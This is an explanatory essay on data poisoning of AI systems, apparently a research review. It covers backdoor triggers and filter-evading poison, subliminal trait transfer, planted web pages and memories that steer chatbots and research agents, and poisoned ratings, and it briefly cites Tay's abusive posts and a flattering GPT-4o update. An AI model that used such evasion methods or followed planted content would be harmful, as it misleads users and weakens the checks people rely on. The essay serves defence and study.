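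The project's stated aim is general damage, so its share of the data is the better measure. In a dataset of a billion documents, 14 poisoned ones would be a rate of 0.0000014%. To reach 0.1%, a million would have to get through. Code is the project's best chance, since filters remove very little of it. But the filters that Zhang and colleagues tested process files from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the code to one. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered output, so its effect is unknown. On present evidence, the project is more of a nuisance to crawlers than a threat to any large model.

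Smaller efforts with a narrower target have had more visible results. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false information to AI systems. It also reports that coordinated groups once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on web pages retrieved when the user searches, so a false story can reach it without passing through curation or training. The story only has to appear in the few pages the system looks up.

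The tarpit page in FineWeb shows only that unwanted text can get into a dataset, since one page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is unlikely to change anything. Pliny the Liberator's 2025 jailbreak of DeepSeek R1, described earlier, is closer to a real training attack. It relied on a single behaviour that people could trigger deliberately, and dilution protects least against behaviours of that kind.

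### An experiment that could settle it

The existing studies change too many things at once. A better experiment would keep the model's size fixed and vary the clean data and the poison separately. For example, researchers could train models on 20 billion and 200 billion tokens, with 2,500 and 25,000 poisoned documents in each:

| Poisoned documents | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
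| 2,500 | Base rate | One-tenth of base rate |
| 25,000 | Ten times base rate | Base rate |

If the outcome depends on the number of poisoned documents, the two results in each row should match. If it depends on their share of the training data, the two results at the base rate should match, even though one model was trained on ten times as much poisoned data.

Each model could carry three planted behaviours: an action that needs a trigger, a false claim about a much-discussed subject and a false claim about an obscure one. The researchers would first count the honest documents on each subject. They would then run the poisoned documents through ordinary curation and rewriting, add new ones until the planned number had survived, and give all the models the same later training. They would measure the success rate per attempt after every stage, with at least five runs of each combination because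 Hu and colleagues' results varied so much across three runs. They would then repeat the experiment at several model sizes.

This is affordable for models of moderate size. Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 4.5 days with 16 graphics processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours. Twenty pretraining runs of the design above would take about 38,000 processor-hours, or roughly $114,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Testing models as large as the leading commercial ones would cost far more, and probably only the companies that build them could do it.

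If the success of a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents, and the success of propaganda about a widely discussed subject depended on their share of the training data, developers could use larger datasets to weaken that propaganda. They would still need other protection against backdoors and against lies about subjects few people write about.

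## Whether poison can be told apart from unusual but honest data

People who screen data believe that attacks are detectable. A textbook published by eCampusOntario gives the usual reason, that poisoned items must differ from the rest of the training data to influence the model. Critics reply that honest data can have any trait a filter looks for. A patient with a very rare disease stands out in a set of hospital records, and a poem in dialect stands out among a million news reports, but both teach the model something useful. If the critics are right, a filter can find unusual items but can't tell which of them are attacks.

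### Hats, antlers and tennis balls

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues illustrated the critics' case by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The labels stayed correct, and people do sometimes put hats on cats. A model trained on the altered collection became more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when someone added a hat to it. The hat was both a backdoor trigger and an ordinary feature that happened to be common among the cats.

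An attacker may not have to alter the training data to exploit a backdoor. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the unmodified ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. So finding a trigger in a finished model doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

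Two collections of labelled photographs of cats in hats could be identical even if an attacker added the hats in one and the owners dressed up their cats in the other. A filter that examines only the pictures and labels must treat both collections the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them, however much computing power it has. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors has to assume something about the honest data or the attack, even if its designers don't realise it.

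### Assumptions that make detection possible

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind existing defences and explain how each can fail:

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items form a separate group inside the network | Spectral signatures, clustering | The attacker makes them blend in there too |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | Searches for such triggers | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
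| Learning from poisoned items doesn't help with honest ones | Inverse self-paced learning | The poisoned items have correct labels |
| Common patterns are enough for good accuracy | Voting among separately trained models | The model also needs rare patterns |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average score on items with some feature when $k$ of its training items have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

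$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A model may learn a lot about a rare dog breed from a picture of it, but it learns very little about grass from one more picture with grass in it.

A successful backdoor must have high strength at some value of $k$. If 100 poisoned pictures raise an attack's success rate from 0 to 90%, at least one of them must add 0.9 percentage points or more. But the backdoor's strength may be low at the value of $k$ where the defender measures it, and an honest feature may be stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that a stronger honest feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. That should satisfy a defender who only wants to prevent manipulation, but not one who also wants to keep honest pictures.

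They measured strength by training 100,000 small networks, mostly on random halves of CIFAR-10, and estimating how much each training picture affected the answers. They then removed the 10% of pictures that seemed most likely to share a strong feature, and trained a new network. The table covers four of their eight tests and shows accuracy on pictures with the trigger. Without a defence, accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 87%.

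| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 10%, correct labels | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method was the most consistent, though inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight tests. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Spectral signatures, which had done well in Tran and colleagues' experiments, helped little in three of the four tests with wrong labels, but in the other they raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 49.6% to 78.2%.

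In one test with 5% poison, the new assumption failed at first. Half of the poisoned pictures were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding another had no effect and the measured strength was almost zero. The researchers solved this by training on random subsets containing 30% of the data instead of 50%. They could see the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

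### Attackers who plan for the filter

An attacker can exploit a filter's assumptions. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five common filters, which removed items that were, for example, far from the average of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or hard for a trained model to fit. Even with the filters in place, adding poisoned items equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

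The same filters had stopped every older attack the researchers tried, because those attacks weren't designed to evade them. The new attacks coordinated the poisoned items so that each one looked normal by the filter's measure. A filter that flags isolated items, for instance, will miss a poisoned item that has other poisoned items close by.

The attacker in these experiments had a lot of help, including a copy of the clean training data and knowledge of how the defender would train. The classifiers were also simple and linear, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but they support Xiang and colleagues' earlier warning about defences that nobody has yet deliberately attacked.

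Filters can also do badly against poisoned data that was not designed specifically to evade them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a company that fine-tunes a language model on questions and answers submitted by the public. Their poisoned examples made the finished model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 of these examples with 5,040 honest ones and tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. They ran each detector on the questions, the answers, and both together.

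Five of the ten settings found no poison, and the language model found 4.1% of it. A detector called CVDD did best when it looked only at the answers. It found 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Flagging 2% of the data at random would have found about 2% of the poison, so the answers contained some sign of the poisoning. But 61 poisoned examples would have remained, and in some of the researchers' tests 50 were enough to triple the amount of text the model revealed.

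The result for a detector called DATE is also weaker than it looks. Using only the questions, DATE found 40% of the poison, but just 2% of what it flagged was poisoned. The attack used the same few questions repeatedly, and the researchers had removed duplicate questions before the test, so 40% may mean two distinct questions out of five. If so, removing duplicates also removed repetition that could have helped identify the poison. Li and colleagues' TraceGuard checks for this kind of repetition, but Furukawa and Oprea didn't test it.

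### Traits in text that never mentions them

Cloud and colleagues reported experiments in 2025 on subliminal learning, the earlier example of a trait passing through harmless-looking text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, its answer is sometimes "cat", although its fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

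The effect usually requires the teacher and student to share an origin. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that it fell almost to zero when a Qwen model learned from data written by GPT-4o. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation that two models with the same starting parameters respond to training in related ways. A small training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also brings its other behaviour closer, including which animals it favours. Training an unrelated model on the same numbers doesn't have this side effect.

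Even between related models, the effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training and up to 50.4% afterwards. The higher figure required the same standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples. Without any standing instructions, it was 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on.

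The numbers do contain a trace of the teacher model, but a defender would have trouble finding it. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work found that the effect comes from the places in the text where the teacher and student would predict different tokens, and that excluding those tokens from training eliminated it. To find them, a defender would have to know which model wrote the data and have access to that model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise argues that the signal's dependence on a shared starting point limits which audits can work.

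Draganov and colleagues transferred a diffuse bias between unrelated models. None of the data-level defences they tried consistently stopped it, though most of their datasets were entirely poisoned.

### A mark on the whole dataset

A bias can be invisible in each text and still show up in the average. Suppose it shifts some measurable property of each text by 0.05 standard deviations. Random variation in the average of $n$ texts is only $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, so with 10,000 texts the shift is

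$$0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$$

times as large as the random variation, which is easy to detect.

Jürß and Liò applied this idea to datasets like those from *Phantom Transfer*. They turned each answer into a vector, subtracted the vector of a clean model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 topics closest to this average in a list of several hundred. When they had a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, the 20 topics included one related to the hidden bias 97% of the time and one related to some other bias 7% of the time. When they had to use different models for comparison, the figures were 57% and 11%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.46. This is probably because models have different writing styles, and averaging over more texts doesn't remove a difference in style.

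These datasets were fully poisoned, which makes a shift in the average much easier to detect. If only 1% of the texts in the earlier example carried the bias, the average shift would be 0.0005 standard deviations, and the defender would need 100 million texts to detect it as clearly as before.

The method finds a topic but not an attitude towards it, so a dataset that praised Britain and one that criticised it might look the same. Honest answers written by British volunteers would probably also point to Britain, and the measurement couldn't show whether anyone had meant to influence the model.

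### Where poison does show

Cruder attacks are much easier to catch. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on a dataset in which some examples contained a made-up trigger word. Without a description of the attack, a filter that compared word frequencies with those in ordinary data caught every poisoned example and flagged no honest ones. A language model acting as judge, also without a description, caught them all too but wrongly flagged 6% of the honest examples. When the researchers described the attack to the judge, it also caught every poisoned example in four subtler datasets, with almost no false positives, but a real defender would rarely have such a description.

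Comparing data with an outside source of truth can also reveal poison. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues placed false medical statements in the Pile, a well-known training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that a poison rate of 0.001% increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests didn't change. About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

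The researchers then checked what the models wrote against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, says the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about four in five flags were correct.

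This check flags a false statement whether the model learned it from an attacker, learned it from an honest mistake or made it up. It therefore doesn't identify poisoned data, but the defender doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. A true discovery may be missing from the graph or contradict it, and the check could then flag it as false. An attacker could also corrupt the graph, since researchers build such graphs from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether someone could do this with machine-written text.

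### What would settle it for each kind of target

The evidence suggests that screening works against visible triggers, such as made-up words and coloured patches, at least when attackers don't adapt. A blind test could show how well it works beyond these cases. One team would study the filters and then prepare clean and poisoned datasets, some with as few as 250 poisoned items. Another team would try to identify the poisoned datasets and remove the poison. The clean datasets should include unusual but honest data, such as pictures of cats in hats, so that the test also measures how much good data the filters discard.

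No such test could show who put a hat on a particular cat. If that matters, the developer needs provenance records. Often it doesn't, because the same repair makes sense whether the pattern came from an attacker or from cat owners. The developer can check whether adding a hat changes the model's answers and, if it does, add pictures of dogs and horses in hats to the training data.

To catch checkable falsehoods, a defender needs a reference that covers the subject and that the attacker can't edit. Alber and colleagues' results are encouraging for established medical facts. Researchers could test how well the approach handles unusual but honest data by trying it on true findings published after the graph was last updated. If it rejected most of them, it would still help catch dangerous advice but would be a poor way to choose training data.

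The critics' case is strongest for diffuse preferences, because there is often no correct answer to check against. Researchers could run Jürß and Liò's method on datasets with 1% or 10% poison and on honest collections with a natural slant. If the honest collections scored as high as the poisoned ones, the method could detect a slant but not determine whether an attack caused it.

It may be easier to look for such preferences in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias straightforward to find by repeatedly asking a model about sensitive topics. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly, a language model acting as judge flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary biased models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The judge did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that people disagree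 about what a neutral answer would be. Better detectors can't resolve that disagreement, so developers have to decide which preferences they will accept in a model, whatever the source.

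## Whether a system that keeps learning can wait for checks

Screening data and questioning a finished model both take time. A developer who spends months on a training run can set aside a few weeks for these checks. A search assistant that answers from a web page seconds after reading it doesn't have that time, and neither does an assistant that saves a note during a conversation. Someone who plants text where such a system will find it may see the effect within hours, then adjust the text and try again.

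A system that learns while in use can also take in its own earlier mistakes as new information. Suppose an assistant reads a planted page that recommends a supplier, and saves a note that this supplier is the best. A month later it finds the note in its memory, with nothing to show that the claim came from a stranger. If it then repeats the claim in an article for a public website, other systems may treat the article as a second source.

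The usual historical example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and meant to learn from the people it talked to. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. It is unclear how much Tay had learned, because some of its worst posts repeated what users had told it to say.

Today's chatbots don't usually adjust their parameters after each conversation. But many of them look things up, save memories and collect ratings, and people have found ways to manipulate all three.

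### Pages that chatbots look up

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it wasn't satire, and for a while the answers seemed to present the ranking more seriously. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain says other people are using the trick too.

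The chatbots almost certainly looked the page up rather than learning its contents in training, despite Schneier's title, since developers don't retrain large models overnight. That makes the damage easier to undo. Less than four hours after Schneier's post appeared, a reader reported asking the chatbot Grok about the contest. Grok answered that Germain had made it up, and mentioned Schneier's blog. Once somebody writes a correction, a retrieval system can pick it up as quickly as it picked up the false claim.

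According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, members of the Reddit group made up a story that Donald Trump had died, and a site called WKNA49 published it as if it were news. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist then cited that site alongside an unrelated ABC News report. A user who saw two sources had some reason to believe the claim, although only one of them supported it. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer.

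These are single cases, and hoaxes that fail rarely make the news. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how often a short planted comment fools research agents, which turn one question into many web searches and write a report from the results. Different searches on a topic kept returning the same few pages where anyone can post, most of them Reddit threads, so an attacker could reach an agent without predicting its exact searches. One agent found the same YouTube video for 11 different questions.

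The researchers didn't post anything on the real web. They ran three open-source agents on 176 questions about 11 topics and intercepted the search results. To the short extract from one frequently found page, they added about 13 words promoting something they had invented, such as a restaurant. The table shows how often the agents found that page and how often their reports named the invention:

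| Agent | Page found | Invention named, all runs | Invention named when page found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The study's summary uses the figures in the last column, but the middle column better shows what an attacker could expect. Success also depended on the topic. When agents found the page, two of them named an invented roadside-assistance service in at least two-thirds of their reports, but none named an invented cryptocurrency in more than 30%. These figures are rough because each topic had only about 16 questions.

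Giving the agents more to read provided only limited protection. In another test, they received whole Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with a longer planted passage. The passage made up less than 4% of the text, but the agents still named the invention in 30% to 53% of the runs with the passage.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial agents without posting on the real web, so they looked at which sites those agents cited. Sites that publish users' contributions supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI's equivalent. The risk may therefore differ greatly between products.

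Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that sellers of peptides, which some people take as supplements, have already been spamming a Reddit forum to manipulate these systems. To estimate the possible harm, Zhang and colleagues asked one of their agents 460 questions about supplements. In 10% of its reports, the agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

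### Swaying chatbots or filling gaps

Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating tech reporters, so Germain had no competition. Southern (2026) describes an experiment with a similar result in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about several topics on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Within a week, four tools were citing a concept the researchers had made up, but the posts on most of the other topics had no effect.

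Researchers disagree about whether state propaganda can influence chatbots on subjects that better sources already cover. Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year that few people read, and some researchers suspect that chatbots are the intended audience. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found disinformation in only 5% of the answers from four chatbots, and references to the network in 8%. They concluded that chatbots mostly cite Pravda when better sources have written little on the subject. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference, since a test built around the network's own stories will include more of these poorly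 covered subjects than a broader test.

A propagandist can also create a gap by inventing an event, or try to publish more than everyone else. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. The aim was to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. An advertising firm received nearly a million dollars for the work, but there is no public evidence that it changed any chatbot's answers.

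Gap-filling can't explain every case. People have written a great deal about Mexican restaurants in Austin, Texas, yet an agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiments added an invented one to its recommendations. A list can always include another name without contradicting the other sources. Planted text may therefore work best on subjects with few sources and on requests for recommendations, and worst on well-documented facts. Certified retrieval offers little help on subjects with few sources, because a vote among documents needs several honest ones.

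### Planted memories

A planted page affects an answer only when the system finds it, but a planted memory can affect any later conversation with the same user. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant such a memory. Many of the links were behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contained both a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

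The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one of them sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours people had reported earlier.

A memory of this kind is a form of source weighting in which the source sets its own weight. It can also benefit people with no connection to the company. Microsoft points out that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust the comments strangers leave there.

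Microsoft's protections include separating the user's instructions from outside content. These links blur that distinction because they put a company's words in the box where the user normally types. To classify those words correctly, the assistant would have to record that they came from a link. Microsoft also filters known attack patterns, monitors for new ones and lets users view and delete saved memories. However, someone who clicked a button weeks ago has little reason to check those memories. Microsoft doesn't report how well any of these measures works.

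Better measurements exist for agents that vote over their saved memories. In the *SMSR* experiments described earlier, grouping answers by verdict made an attack much less successful but didn't stop it.

### Ratings that teach false facts

People who rate a chatbot's answers can only approve or reject what the model has produced. Because they can't write its training text, developers have generally considered ratings a low-risk source. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could still teach a model something false. The simulated attacker used prompts that made the model state a falsehood some of the time, and approved the answer whenever it did. The developer then trained the model on these ratings and ordinary ones.

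In one test with invented financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false statement in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without them. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, as it did in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. The reason is probably similar too, since few ordinary ratings concern the attacker's chosen subject.

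Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When the model answered in its own words, it mostly went back to what it had learned before, even after training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. After training on 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

Insecure code was an exception. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, the danger is greatest where a bad habit is already common, as in programming.

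The main results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and they depended on the training method. With another method, called DPO, the paper reports effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. A developer could also notice or cap a single account that submits 100 ratings on the same odd subject, although a Sybil attacker could spread them across 100 accounts.

### Forgetting helps the attacker

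Some attacks move a system so gradually that no single step looks wrong. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple detector of the kind used to protect computer networks. It calculates the mean of the data it has learned from and accepts any new point within distance 1 of that mean. Each accepted point becomes part of the data.

Suppose the attacker has to move the mean by 5 to get the detector to accept a point at distance 6. The quickest way is to keep submitting points at the edge of what the detector accepts, always on the same side. The number of points needed depends on which old points the detector discards.

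If it holds 1,000 points, and each new one replaces a point at the mean, every poisoned point moves the mean by 1/1,000. The attacker needs

$$5 \times 1{,}000 = 5{,}000$$

poisoned points. If the detector starts with the same 1,000 points but keeps everything, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first moves the mean by about 1/1,000, but the thousandth moves it by only half as much. After $i$ poisoned points, the mean has moved by about

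$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{1{,}000}\right)$$

which reaches 5 when $i$ is

$$1{,}000 \times (e^5 - 1) \approx 147{,}000$$

If the system keeps everything, the attacker needs almost 30 times as many points, and the gap grows the farther the attacker wants to move the mean. Moving it by 10 would take about 22 million points, compared with 10,000 if the system doesn't keep everything.

The same arithmetic applies to legitimate changes in the data. Suppose a factory installs a new machine that raises every reading by 0.5. A detector that uses only the latest 1,000 readings will adjust completely after 1,000 new ones, while a detector that has kept a million old readings will adjust by only 0.0005. Discarding old readings makes a detector more adaptable but less secure, so an operator who wants it to follow real changes can't simply have it keep every reading.

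Limiting the attacker's share of the data is a better solution. The calculations above assume that every new point is poisoned. If honest points keep arriving too, they pull the mean back towards where it started, and the pull gets stronger as the mean moves away. Let $\nu$ be the poisoned share of new points and $D$ the distance the mean has moved. On average, the push and the pull balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the mean settles at

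$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean by only about 0.05 on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 5 would require controlling five-sixths of the data.

This result assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In practice, some honest points will fall outside the limit as the mean moves, and the detector will stop learning from data that had limited the movement. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule: if the detector rejects more than a set share of honest points, the operator restores a safe earlier version and temporarily turns learning off. With 5% poisoned data and a 1% limit on false positives, the mean can move by about 0.06 on average.

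But even a small drift may be enough for a real attack. Kloft and Laskov tried 20 kinds of attack on a detector trained on 250 recorded web requests, with the attacker supplying all the new data. Every attack succeeded after fewer than 90 poisoned requests, and some needed none.

### Five ways to slow a system down

The most direct protection is quarantine, which holds new data back until it passes a check or a set time elapses. This gives moderators and other readers time to remove a planted comment. Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying Wikipedia snapshots for the same reason. The system must reread the page when the time is up, or it will learn from text that a moderator has already deleted.

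Waiting doesn't protect a system from false text that nobody removes. Germain's page was on his own website, where no moderator would have removed it. Reddit told AdNews that it hasn't acted against the group behind the rabies story because the content is clearly satire. The story gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, and the AI Incident Database dates the false answer to 25 June. If the group posted the story around 7 June, a two-week quarantine would have ended before the false answer appeared. Zhang and colleagues mention that one editor's hundreds of fake articles about Russian history stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade.

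Automatic checks during the quarantine would need to be better than the simple ones Zhang and colleagues tried. One check measured how predictable each piece of text was, since some older attacks relied on garbled strings. But the planted comments were more fluent than real Reddit comments, so a filter that removed awkward text would have mostly removed honest people's writing. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other.

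Another option is to store trusted memories, such as preferences the user has confirmed, separately from untrusted ones, such as notes from web pages and tools. The assistant could use an untrusted note for facts but not to choose which company to recommend, and only the user could move a note to the trusted store. Any note the assistant writes should carry the label of its least trusted source. Otherwise a planted claim becomes trusted as soon as the assistant summarises it. Labels may not be enough, since text labelled untrusted can still influence a model.

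A third protection is to limit how much any one update can change the system. This prevents sudden damage but not gradual drift. In the detector that held 1,000 points, no single point could move the mean by more than 0.001, but 5,000 points still moved it by 5. The operator therefore also needs to limit the total change since a person last reviewed the system. Legitimate change will sometimes reach that limit too, which will require a review but won't prevent the system from adapting.

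Operators can also test each update on fixed, trusted data and release it only if it passes. They should compare it with a fixed earlier version as well as the latest one. Suppose each weekly update lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and the operator rejects any update that is more than 0.5 points worse than the version before. Every update passes, and after a year the system has lost more than 10 points. If the operator had also compared each update with the original version, the third would have failed because the total loss had reached 0.6 points.

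Such tests detect only the problems they measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company said that the results of its pre-release tests had looked good, and that a new training signal based on users' ratings may have contributed to the flattery. No attacker was involved, but the same tests might also have missed a deliberate attempt to change the model's tone.

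OpenAI's repair used the remaining protection, rollback. Rollback works well for a model that everyone shares, but saved memories are harder to roll back because they are scattered across users' accounts and mixed with notes that people want to keep. An operator who recorded the link or page behind each memory could delete all the memories from one campaign. Without that record, the operator would have to search by wording or erase everything saved since the campaign began. Rollback also can't recover money already spent on a bad recommendation.

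### Measuring whether delay is affordable

How much a delay helps depends on how long planted text stays up, which Zhang and colleagues didn't measure. If moderators removed half of the remaining planted comments every 12 hours, a one-day wait would let through a quarter of them and a three-day wait about 1.6%. But if moderators never noticed a fifth of the comments, no delay could reduce the share below 20%. Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and its records should show how long each one was visible. Those records would omit the fakes that Reddit missed, so researchers would also need to plant harmless test comments on a forum whose members had agreed to it.

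Researchers could also measure how much accuracy a system loses by waiting. They could answer a large sample of real questions from copies of the web that were an hour, a day and a week old, then compare the accuracy of those answers with that of answers from live pages, separately for each kind of question. A week-old copy would be useless for last night's election results but might work as well as a live page for advice on antivirus software.

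Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that waiting could reduce the quality of reports only slightly. When they blocked eight sites that publish users' contributions, including Reddit and Wikipedia, the average quality score of one agent's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, because it removes useful first-hand experience that their scoring may not capture. A delay would exclude less than a block, since older comments would remain available. Human readers could judge whether reports based on comments at least three days old were noticeably less useful.

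Memory and ratings probably don't need such an elaborate test. An assistant can use a new preference for the rest of a conversation and ask the user to confirm it before saving it, which takes one extra click. Developers who train on ratings in periodic batches could use the existing delay between collecting ratings and training on them to look for groups of accounts that rate the same unusual claims.

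## What protection costs

A system that waits for checks works with somewhat older data. Strict hash checks discard legitimate pages that have changed, and filters discard legitimate pages that merely look odd. Other drawbacks are harder to see and often affect people who had no say in the choice of protection, such as patients with rare diseases or people who write in a dialect.

### Rare knowledge

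A learner that ignores isolated items is safer from poisoned data but worse at unusual cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains the weakness on unusual cases by treating each class, such as "bird", as a mixture of many subgroups, such as one species photographed from below. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so some will appear in the training data exactly once.

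Suppose a subgroup has only one example among $n$ training items. That example is worth learning from if the subgroup makes up about $1/n$ of all future cases, but useless if it makes up far less. The learner can't distinguish useful examples from useless ones, because either kind appears only once. To benefit from the useful ones, it has to memorise the useless ones too, including some with wrong labels.

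Memorising has an exact meaning here. The score for item $i$ is

$$P(\text{gives the label of } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{gives the label of } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

so a high score means that the model could hardly have worked out the label from the other items.

A learner that memorises rare items can also memorise a poisoned item with an invented trigger, because nothing else in the data contradicts it. Feldman points out that a learner doesn't need to memorise a wrong label in a well-represented subgroup, since the other items show the right one. A medical system can therefore ignore one strange page about aspirin without losing much, but not the only page about an obscure disease.

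Feldman also calculates how much accuracy a learner loses by not memorising. He assumes 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training items, with the second most common subgroup half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the items are then the only example of their subgroup. A learner that doesn't fit these items has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common classes.

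Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures. About 32% of the pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorised pictures included mislabelled ones as well as useful rare ones. Stronger evidence comes from 1,298 test pictures that each depended heavily on a single training picture. They made up only 2.6% of the test set, so worse performance on them would barely change average accuracy.

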